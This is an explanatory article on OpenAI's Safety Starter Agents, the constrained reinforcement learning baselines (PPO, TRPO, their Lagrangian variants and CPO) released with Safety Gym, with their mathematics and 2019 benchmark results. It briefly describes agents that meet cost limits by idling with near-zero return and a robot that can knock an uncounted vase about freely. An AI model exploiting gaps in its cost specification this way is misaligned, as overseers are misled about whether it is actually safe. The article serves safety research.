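# OpenAI Safety Starter Agents: the constrained reinforcement learning baselines released with Safety Gym

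## The release and the problem it addressed

Safety Starter Agents is a repository of reinforcement learning code that OpenAI published on 21 November 2019. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The repository's core is five algorithms for training such agents. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) train an agent on reward alone. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) also train the agent to keep the number of unsafe events, which is counted separately from reward, under a limit.

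OpenAI released the code alongside a paper and Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot has to complete a task in a cluttered space without hitting obstacles. In the paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued that researchers should state the problem of safe learning in one common form. They offered Safety Gym as a common test and reported the scores of the five algorithms so that others could compare new methods against them. The starter agents are the code that produced those scores. PPO and TRPO, which ignore safety, are included mostly to check the tasks. If they had behaved safely anyway, the tasks would not have been a useful test of safe learning.

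The release addressed safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error while limiting the harm done during the trials. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the release, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm may flail at random and could hit somebody. A fence or a cut-off switch is enough for an arm, but OpenAI was worried about systems that work under a wider range of conditions, where no fence is available.

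In 2019, unsafe exploration was largely a concern about the future. Reinforcement learning's well-known successes in Go, StarCraft and Dota came from training in simulators, where an agent's mistakes harm no one. Ray and colleagues expected developers to start training agents in the real world, because simulators are poor at reproducing things like how people respond to an AI system. They also thought research results were hard to compare, because each paper used its own tasks and measurements. The closest thing to a shared benchmark, a 2017 collection of small grid worlds for AI safety, had only one environment for safe exploration.

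### Reinforcement learning in outline

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a chapter of the company's tutorial Spinning Up in Deep RL, presents reinforcement learning as a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation (for a robot, its sensor readings) and takes an action (how hard to drive each motor). The environment then returns a reward, a number that scores how things stand. A run of the loop from start to finish is an episode. The return of an episode $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards:

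$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$$

An agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi$. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$. The policies here are random, so given a state $s_t$, the network produces a probability distribution over actions and the agent draws one from it, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)$. Because the draws are random, and the environment may be too, the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes. The quantity to maximize is therefore the expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R(\tau)]$, which researchers estimate by averaging over many episodes and often just call the return.

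To improve a policy, an algorithm needs to know which actions were good ones, and the raw return is a bad guide to that, since a mediocre action in a lucky position can still come before a high score. The advantage corrects for the position:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. If a robot's expected return from some position is 10, and turning left there leads to 12 on average, then turning left has an advantage of +2, and training should make it more likely. The same definition works for quantities other than reward, and the constrained algorithms also use it to compute an advantage for harm.

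An agent must try an action, or a similar one, to learn what it leads to. Random policies are useful for this exploration, but exploration also creates the safety problem, because some of the actions a badly informed agent tries will be dangerous.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and probabilities of moving to each next state that depend only on the current state and action. Ray and colleagues proposed that work on safe exploration should standardize on an extension called the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), citing a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_k$, each with its own threshold $d_i$. A policy is admissible if its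 expected cost $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is at most $d_i$ for every $i$, and the problem is to find the admissible policy with the highest return.

For their experiments they folded all the safety requirements into a single constraint:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

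Here $c_t$ is 1 on any step where the agent does something unsafe, whatever the source, and 0 otherwise. The designer picks the cost limit $d$. In the 2019 experiments, $d$ was 25 and episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so an agent stayed within the limit if it averaged no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode.

The benchmark's constraint limits only the average cost across episodes. An agent with no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth averages 25, so it satisfies the constraint as well as an agent with 25 unsafe steps in every episode. For a robot near people, the difference could matter a good deal. The CMDP framework allows stricter conditions, and Ray and colleagues mention several from earlier work: a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level, a cap on the expected cost of the worst fraction of outcomes, or a separate limit for every state.

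The formula also sets no limit on damage during training, because it only defines which final policies are acceptable. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended that researchers also report the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps taken.

### Choosing an outcome instead of a penalty

Ordinary reinforcement learning can discourage harm by subtracting a penalty from the reward, with the size of the penalty fixed before training. OpenAI explains why a constraint is still needed with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip it completes and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car can profit from driving recklessly even after paying the fines.

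Suppose a car in training gains 10 points for each trip and loses 5 for each collision. A careful car completes four trips an hour and scores 40. A reckless one completes eight, hits something four times, and scores 80 − 20 = 60, so training favours recklessness. Any penalty above 10 would reverse this, but to calculate that threshold the designer would have to know beforehand how many trips and collisions each style of driving produces, which is what training is supposed to discover. If the designer sets an extremely high penalty to be safe, a beginner that crashes all the time may find that it does best by staying parked.

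In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine. OpenAI described the approach as "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". With a limit of one collision an hour, the fine rises as long as the reckless driving continues, until it passes 10 and careful driving earns more reward. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian adjust their penalties in roughly this way.

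Ray and colleagues also argue that in engineering, making a system safe generally means keeping it away from hazards, which is already a constraint. They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which reducing harm further makes no useful difference. The cost limit marks that point, and methods that treat safety as one more objective to trade off have no standard equivalent.

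Ray and colleagues found other researchers' definitions of safety less convincing. They thought that defining safety through the reward, for instance as low variance in return or as return that never drops during training, confused doing the task well with doing it safely. Another definition called an agent safe if it can undo anything it does, which rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

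The argument against fixed penalties seems right as far as it goes, but the designer still has to choose a number. A tolerable collision rate is easier to discuss with a regulator or an engineer than a penalty in units of reward, but the method doesn't help decide what is tolerable. A bigger problem is the gap between the formalism and the aim of safe training. Ray and colleagues' second criticism of fixed penalties is that they ignore safety *during* training. They hold that constraints fix this if the agent satisfies them while exploring, but getting it to do so is most of the problem. In the car example, the penalty rises because collisions have happened. In its announcement, OpenAI looks forward to a car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. All five benchmarked algorithms lack both a model of the environment and a memory of past experience, and Ray and colleagues concede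 in their conclusion that standard algorithms of this type cannot learn this way, because they have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

### Whether constraints only move the alignment problem

A more basic objection came from people working on alignment, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends. In the paper's wording, their critique was that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around". Reward functions that look correct often reward the wrong thing. A constrained agent still needs a reward function, and it also needs a cost function, which can go wrong in the same ways. The cost function may leave out some kind of harm or accidentally encourage a new one.

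Ray and colleagues do not really dispute that hand-written cost functions can fail, but they reply that nobody has to write them by hand. By 2019 researchers had several ways to learn a reward function from human data, for example from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, and the same techniques can learn a cost function. So constraints are compatible with that research.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also conjectures that separating reward from cost would make learning easier. A reward function for assembling widgets is of little use for assembling anything else, but a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. An agent that moves to a new job could keep its prohibitions and learn only the new goal.

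This is plausible, but it was explicitly presented as a conjecture, and the 2019 experiments did not test it. Every cost in Safety Gym is a rule that its designers programmed, and OpenAI listed combining constraints with human preferences as an open problem. The reply shows that constraints do not harm alignment research, but it leaves open whether they help.

### The Safety Gym tasks

Safety Gym runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and comes with three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel, so it has to coordinate both motors even to go straight. Doggo is a four-legged robot with twelve controls, two at each hip and one at each knee. It has to learn to walk before it can do anything else, though its body is designed to stay upright and move around a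 little even when the controls are random.

Each robot can face three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a marked circle, and a new circle appears elsewhere when it arrives. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it moves a box into a marked circle. The robot earns a reward for completing the task and a little for getting closer, so that it gets feedback early in training, before it can complete the task reliably.

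The things to avoid behave differently from one another. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive straight through, at a cost. Vases are light objects that move when touched, pillars are rigid, and gremlins are objects that move about by themselves. Three robots, three tasks and three levels of difficulty make 27 environments. The nine at level 0 contain nothing unsafe and exist for debugging, which leaves 18 with constraints:

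| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hazards; one vase, free to hit | More hazards, and vases that count |
| Button | Hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, wrong buttons |
| Push | Hazards; one pillar, free to hit | More hazards, and pillars that count |

The vase in the easier Goal task illustrates the alignment objection on a small scale. The cost function doesn't include the vase, so a robot can knock it around for the whole episode and still have a perfect safety record.

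Every episode starts with a new random layout because Ray and colleagues wanted agents to learn to steer around obstacles in general rather than memorize a path, which many older benchmarks allowed. The robot detects objects through simulated lidar, with a separate ring of readings for each kind of object.

At each step, the environment returns a cost of 0 or 1, separate from the reward. The cost is in a dictionary called `info`, along with a breakdown by type of object, as in `{'cost_hazards': 0.0, 'cost': 0.0}`. Algorithms that use only the reward, such as PPO and TRPO, can therefore run on these tasks without using the cost. Safety Gym does not set the cost limit, which Ray and colleagues regarded as a decision for the human designer.

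### What the repository contains

SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*, a third-party summary of the repository, lists the five algorithms from the paper. It also lists experimental versions of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, and SAC-Lagrangian, neither of which the paper reports on. Given the concession in the paper about algorithms without memory, these two were arguably the more interesting direction, but they came without benchmark results. The repository also includes scripts to rerun the paper's experiments, plot the results and test trained policies. Users have to install Safety Gym separately, and a rerun on a different machine may not give exactly the same numbers. OpenAI wrote the code to make the algorithms easy to compare, and did not try to make any of them learn as fast as possible.

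The repository has the permissive MIT licence, according to the record of a copy in Ecosyste.ms' *safety-starter-agents*. OpenAI has since archived both the repository and Safety Gym. Users of Safety Gym should expect no updates, according to its README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym*. The starter agents have aged worse than their algorithms. They depend on version 1 of the machine learning library TensorFlow, a version that had been obsolete for years when Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wrote *OmniSafe*. They credited the repository with helping later researchers, but complained that nobody had maintained it and offered their own framework.

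## How the five agents learn

All five agents learn in a repeating cycle. The agent runs its current policy for a fixed number of steps while the algorithm records observations, actions, rewards and costs. The algorithm uses this batch to estimate which actions turned out better than the policy's average. It adjusts the policy to make those actions more likely, discards the batch and starts again with the new policy. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian also adjust a penalty on cost during training.

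In the 2019 experiments, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for Point and Car and 60,000 for Doggo. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so each check of whether a policy was safe enough relied on only 30 or 60 episodes. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, or about 330 updates, and Doggo for 100 million, or about 1,700.

Each agent estimates advantages using a second neural network, which predicts the expected return from each state. The algorithm compares the reward that followed an action with this prediction. The constrained agents also do this for cost, where a positive advantage means the action led to more cost than predicted.

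The agents differ in how they limit the size of a policy update and in what they do about cost:

| Limit on each update | Ignores cost | Adjusts a penalty gradually | Solves for the cost limit at every update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust region | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
| Clipping and early stopping | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | |

### TRPO and PPO

An update has to be small because a batch only describes the policy that produced it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced CPO, start from an exact formula for the gain in return when a new policy $\pi'$ replaces an old one $\pi$:

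$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

Return here is discounted, so a reward $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The term $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, which is hard to estimate because nobody has run that policy yet. For example, a robot that has just learned to cut across corners will drive over parts of the floor that the old batch barely covers.

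TRPO, which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, uses the states that the old policy visited instead. This works if the two policies behave alike, so TRPO looks for the best policy within a fixed distance of the current one, $\pi_k$:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

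$\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states visited. The policies within the bound $\delta$ form the trust region. TRPO measures distance between action probabilities rather than weights because a small change in a network's weights can change its behaviour a lot or hardly at all.

Solving this problem exactly is too expensive for a neural network, so TRPO approximates the objective by a straight line with gradient $g$ and the KL divergence by a quadratic function with matrix $H$. The best step then has a formula:

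$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{T}H^{-1}g}}\; H^{-1}g$$

Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ turns the gradient towards directions that gain a lot of reward for little change in behaviour, and the square root scales the step to reach the edge of the trust region. $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter of the policy. Ray and colleagues' networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the 65,536 weights between those layers are enough to give $H$ more than four billion entries. TRPO therefore uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates $H^{-1}g$ through a series of multiplications that take less computation than inverting $H$. Because these approximations can be inaccurate, TRPO finishes with a backtracking line search. It tries the full step and, if the result fails its checks, shrinks the step and tries again.

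PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces most of this machinery with a change to the objective. Let $w_t(\theta)$ be the probability of the action taken at step $t$ under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes the average over the batch of

$$\min\left(w_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(w_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A_t\right)$$

*Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the later library Safe Policy Optimization, gives a clip range of 0.2, which sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.2. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves PPO's objective only until the action is 1.2 times as likely as before. If the advantage is negative, lowering the action's probability improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.8 times its old value. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping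 never removes the incentive to reverse a change in the wrong direction.

Clipping removes the incentive to move far from the old policy, but the new policy can still do so. PPO takes many small gradient steps on the same batch, and because all actions share one network, a step that improves one action can push another past the clip range. Ray and colleagues based their PPO on the version in OpenAI's tutorial Spinning Up, which uses early stopping to end updates on a batch when the KL divergence from the old policy grows too large.

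The repository's PPO lacks several refinements found in other versions. According to SourcePulse, it does not normalize observations or rewards (rescale them to a standard range), and it does not clip the value loss, which would limit how fast the value network's predictions change. The lack of normalization may have hurt performance on Safety Gym in particular. Its designers tried to keep sensor readings small but found that some were still large, and they suggested that shifting and scaling observations might help in practice.

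### PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian

The Lagrangian agents turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by putting a price on cost. With $J_r$ for expected return and $J_c$ for expected cost per episode, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\theta) - \lambda\left(J_c(\theta) - d\right)$$

The variable $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, and this problem is equivalent to the original one. If a policy's cost is over the limit, the bracket is positive, so raising $\lambda$ lowers the whole expression without bound, and that policy cannot be the maximum. If a policy is within the limit, the expression is lowest at $\lambda = 0$ (or at any $\lambda$, if cost is exactly at the limit), and only the return remains. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest return among those that respect the limit.

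In practice, nobody can run the inner minimization to completion for every candidate policy. Ray and colleagues' agents alternate between the two sides, taking gradient steps that increase the expression in $\theta$ and decrease it in $\lambda$. The slope with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_c - d)$, so going downhill means adding a multiple of the excess cost:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\right)$$

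The learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier $\lambda$ changes. Ray and colleagues specify the gradient steps and the condition $\lambda \ge 0$, but not how their code enforces it. Achiam and colleagues write out the version with an explicit maximum, as do Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

The algorithm holds $\lambda$ fixed while it updates the policy. The term $\lambda d$ is then a constant, and each action's score is its reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times its cost advantage.

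The following numbers are illustrative. Let the limit $d$ be 25, the learning rate 0.01 and the starting price 0.5, and suppose that three successive batches have average episode costs of 65, 35 and 20. The last column follows a single action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3, say a short cut through a hazard:

| Average episode cost | Excess over the limit | λ afterwards | Score of the short cut |
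|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.50 | 2 − 1.50 = +0.50 |
| 65 | +40 | 0.90 | 2 − 2.70 = −0.70 |
| 35 | +10 | 1.00 | 2 − 3.00 = −1.00 |
| 20 | −5 | 0.95 | 2 − 2.85 = −0.85 |

At the initial $\lambda$, training makes the short cut more likely. After one high-cost batch, training makes it less likely, although the action is no more dangerous and no less rewarding. Training still discourages the short cut after the third batch, when cost is already below the limit. If cost remained at 20 and the advantages did not change, $\lambda$ would fall by 0.05 per update, and training would favor the short cut again only after six more updates.

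The designer no longer has to guess the penalty, but does have to choose the learning rate $\eta$ and the starting value of $\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.001, the first batch in the example would raise $\lambda$ only to 0.54, and training would continue to encourage the short cut. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation for Ji and colleagues' OmniSafe framework, explains that the agent may earn little reward if either setting is too large and may violate the constraint if they are too small. A poor choice of these settings is less harmful than a poor choice of fixed penalty, since $\lambda$ keeps moving in the right direction, but the agent can still do damage in the meantime. $\lambda$ can also swing back and forth around the right level, a problem that Stooke and colleagues tried to fix.

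TRPO-Lagrangian changes the TRPO step only by replacing $g$ with $g - \lambda b$ throughout, where $b$ is the gradient of cost. PPO-Lagrangian can include the cost in more than one way, and Ray and colleagues do not specify which they use. Stooke and colleagues clip a separate cost objective in the same way as the reward objective. The code in Safe Policy Optimization first combines the two advantages into a single score.

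Both of these later implementations divide the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$. Stooke and colleagues do this because a large $\lambda$ can otherwise change the policy's parameters too much. The weights on reward and cost then add up to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ each counts for half, and at $\lambda = 99$ cost counts for 99%. The 2019 paper doesn't mention this rescaling. It would make no difference to the TRPO-Lagrangian formula above, because the trust region alone sets the length of the step, so multiplying $g - \lambda b$ by a constant has no effect.

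Stooke and colleagues also use separate value networks for reward and cost, where some earlier work trained one network on the two combined. Using separate networks avoids having to relearn the combined predictions whenever $\lambda$ changes, and $\lambda$ may change quickly.

### CPO

With a gradually adjusted price, only the policy at the end of training is sure to respect the limit, and that only if training converges. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy along the way to respect it, at least approximately. CPO therefore adds the cost limit to TRPO's problem as a second constraint on each update:

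$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le d$$

The left-hand side is the new policy's predicted cost, which is the current cost plus the expected change calculated from the cost advantages in the batch. In the theory, $J_c$ is a discounted total, like the return.

CPO then makes the same approximations as TRPO. It replaces predicted reward and predicted cost with straight lines, and the KL divergence with a quadratic function. Writing $x$ for the change in the parameters and $c = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ for the current excess, the problem is

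$$\max_x\; g^{T}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{T}x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^{T}Hx \le \delta$$

The trust region is now an ellipsoid around the current policy, and the cost limit is a flat plane with the acceptable steps on one side. If the whole ellipsoid lies on the acceptable side, the cost limit cannot affect this update and CPO takes the ordinary TRPO step. If the plane cuts through the ellipsoid, CPO looks for the step with the most predicted reward in the acceptable part. The solution points along $H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$, where $\nu$ weights cost against reward, as $\lambda$ does. With a single constraint, as in the 2019 benchmark, a formula gives $\nu$ directly. Several constraints would require a small extra optimization, with one unknown per constraint and one for the trust region.

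If the plane misses the ellipsoid and the ellipsoid lies on the wrong side, no permitted step satisfies the limit. Suppose the current policy averages 35 unsafe steps against a limit of 25, so that cost has to fall by 10. If the largest reduction that the linear model predicts inside the trust region is 15, CPO has acceptable steps to choose from. If the largest is 6, it has none. It then ignores reward altogether and takes a recovery step, which goes as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost fastest:

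$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{T}H^{-1}b}}\; H^{-1}b$$

Whichever step it chooses, CPO ends with a backtracking line search that shrinks the step until estimates from the batch satisfy the constraints. This catches errors from the linear and quadratic approximations but not errors from the batch itself, because the search evaluates the new policy using data collected by the old one.

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how badly an exact solution of CPO's update, before the linear and quadratic approximations, can overshoot:

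$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. A smaller trust region lowers the bound on the violation, but the bound is still loose. With the values from the 2017 paper, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, the second term is about 5,600 times $\epsilon_c$. If cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 200 under any policy. For a limit of 25, the bound therefore rules nothing out unless $\epsilon_c$ is below roughly 0.03, and a single bad state can push it above that. The theorem shows why CPO's design is sensible, but it gives no practical assurance about a particular robot.

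The code also departs from the theorem. OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, which documents a rival to CPO, lists three sources of error: the limited sample of episodes, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. The recovery step is another departure, since the bound applies only when an acceptable step exists. Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that would guarantee rising return and satisfied constraints, provided the first policy was already within the limit. They gave it up because its steps would be too small to be useful when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

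Two more differences are specific to the 2019 benchmark. Ray and colleagues defined the limit on the plain sum of costs over an episode, whereas the theorem concerns the discounted sum. At $\gamma = 0.995$, the discounted sum gives a collision 500 steps into an episode 8% of the weight of one at the start, so a policy could satisfy one limit and violate the other. Ray and colleagues also left out the original algorithm's safety margin, so the starter agents' CPO scores do not test the complete 2017 method. In that method, Achiam and colleagues trained an additional network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added that probability to the cost. This penalized the agent for approaching unsafe states as well as entering them, which helped compensate for CPO's approximation errors.

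### Penalties with and without memory

CPO and the Lagrangian agents both, in effect, subtract a multiple of cost from reward. CPO computes its multiplier $\nu$ at every update using only the current batch. The Lagrangian agents carry their multiplier $\lambda$ over from one update to the next, so it reflects the whole history of violations.

The Lagrangian agent and CPO can score the same short cut very differently. In the third batch of the earlier example, the average cost is 20. The Lagrangian agent still applies a penalty of 0.95 per unit of cost because of the two high-cost batches before it, so the short cut scores −0.85. For CPO, the policy is 5 below the limit of 25. If the linear model predicts that the step with the most reward will keep cost at or below that limit, then $\nu$ is zero and the short cut scores the full +2.

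Achiam and colleagues considered it an advantage to calculate $\lambda$ afresh at each update, because the penalty then has no learning rate to tune and can adjust within a single update. They noted that when $\lambda$ changes slowly, an agent can suddenly learn a new behaviour, such as running, that requires a much higher $\lambda$ than the current one. The agent will then break the limit until $\lambda$ has risen enough.

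Memory is an advantage when predictions are consistently wrong. Suppose the linear model always underestimates the cost of the chosen step by 5. CPO aims for 25, lands on 30, and repeats the mistake at the next update because it keeps no record of the error. A Lagrangian agent stuck at 30 adds 0.05 to its Lagrange multiplier after every batch, at the learning rate used above, and keeps adding until the cost comes down.

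## What the 2019 experiments showed

Ray and colleagues trained each of the five agents on all 18 constrained tasks with three seeds per task, for a total of 270 training runs. A seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness, so using three gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. All the constrained agents had the same cost limit of 25.

The researchers tuned the settings of each type of algorithm by hand until it performed reasonably. They warned readers not to take the scores as the best each type could achieve, and OpenAI called the results preliminary.

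### The three scores

Ray and colleagues recorded the average return, the average cost per episode and the cost rate (total cost per training step). Returns and costs have different scales in different tasks, so before averaging across tasks they compared every run with PPO's final result on the same task:

$$\bar{J}_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d}, \qquad \bar{\rho}_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}$$

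The experiments compare agents on normalized return, violation and cost rate, with PPO scoring 1 on each. The violation score counts only cost above the limit $d$, which is 25 unsafe steps per episode. If PPO averages 65 unsafe steps per episode and another agent averages 45, the other agent's violation is (45 − 25)/(65 − 25) = 0.5. An agent that averages 20 scores 0 rather than a negative number, so a very safe run on one task cannot cancel a violation on another.

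An agent that averages 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode has a cost rate of 0.025, so a run at or below that rate stayed within the limit on average over all of training. This threshold applies only to the raw cost rate. The equivalent normalized score is 0.25 on a task where PPO's cost rate is 0.1, and 0.5 on a task where PPO's cost rate is 0.05.

Ray and colleagues expected some readers to object to using the average cost per step. They preferred it to counting only the cost above the limit because every unsafe event carries some risk, even those the limit allows. The average also lets researchers compare runs of different lengths, though a very long run can make harm done at the start look small.

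A bigger weakness, which they acknowledged, is that the cost rate hides oscillation. An agent that alternates between 0 and 50 unsafe steps per episode has the same cost rate as one with a steady 25. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, call this a cancellation of errors and do not consider it safe in practice. The Lagrangian agents are prone to this oscillation. In experiments from *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), a plain Lagrangian method kept breaking its limit indefinitely even as its average error shrank. A higher learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller.

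An average can also hide bad episodes from a single trained policy, and none of the 2019 scores would reveal them. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports tests on three navigation tasks with the same cost limit of 25. CPO's mean cost was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. PPO-Lagrangian's worst tenth averaged 229.

### The price of staying within the limit

Ray and colleagues ranked every agent that broke the cost limit below every agent that respected it. Between two agents that respected it, one was better if it had a higher return or a lower cost rate and was no worse on the other measure. They counted an average violation score of zero, or within noise of zero, as respecting the limit.

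The averages over all 18 tasks were:

| Agent | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

PPO and TRPO earned the most reward but also took the most unsafe steps, which confirmed that the tasks do not reward safe behaviour by accident. The two Lagrangian agents came close to respecting the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. On a task where PPO averages 65 unsafe steps per episode, TRPO-Lagrangian's violation score of 0.018 would mean exceeding the limit by less than one step. CPO's score of 0.593 would mean exceeding it by about 24 steps, for a total of nearly twice the number allowed.

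By the ranking rule, both Lagrangian agents beat CPO. Neither beats the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate. Part of TRPO-Lagrangian's lead in return comes from TRPO itself, which also had a higher return than PPO. CPO's return is more than twice that of either Lagrangian agent, but CPO incurred far more cost to get it. The experiments do not show what return CPO would have had within the cost limit, or what the Lagrangian agents would have had at CPO's level of cost.

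The averages also conceal large differences between groups of tasks:

| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian return | CPO return | CPO violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.354 | 0.509 | 0.946 | 0.757 |
| Level 2 | 0.126 | 0.153 | 0.621 | 0.428 |
| Point | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 | 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 | 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

The Lagrangian agents' violation scores never exceed 0.054 in these groups, but the amount of return they give up varies. TRPO-Lagrangian's return falls from 0.509 on level 1 to 0.153 on level 2. Level 2 has many more obstacles but the limit is still 25, so an agent has to avoid a larger share of the collisions it would have if it ignored the limit. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, reports a similar trade-off. PPO-Lagrangian kept close to its limits there but often earned the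 lowest reward of the methods tested, and tighter limits lowered its reward further.

CPO's violation score is relative to PPO, whose cost jumps on level 2, so CPO's lower score on that level doesn't mean it was safer there. For example, if PPO exceeded the limit by 40 unsafe steps on level 1 and by 150 on level 2, CPO's scores would translate to 30 and 64 unsafe steps above the limit.

The Doggo robot accounts for about 60% of CPO's overall violation. With Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which ignores the safety constraint, and earned about half of PPO's return. CPO did better with the other two robots, but its violation was still around 0.36.

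Running all 18 tasks takes a lot of computing, so Ray and colleagues recommended six of them for researchers with less computing power. These six are easier than the full set, since four use Point and five are at level 1. TRPO-Lagrangian's return is 0.565 on the six and 0.331 on all 18, so a method's score on the six is a poor guide to its score on the full set.

### Low cost with almost no return

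The Lagrangian agents' results on Doggo are hard to interpret as safe behaviour. PPO-Lagrangian's violation score is 0.021, close to full compliance, but its return is zero to the precision reported. It still ranks above CPO and PPO under the ranking rule. A robot that only shuffled around a hazard-free area could get the same scores, so the result is no evidence that the agent can walk to a goal while avoiding hazards.

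*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about robots that follow instructions indoors. It reports cost alongside task completion and episode length because a lower cost can mean a safer path or an episode that ended before the robot reached its goal. In the 2019 experiments, every episode ran for 1,000 steps, so a low cost could not come from an early ending, but it could still come from idling.

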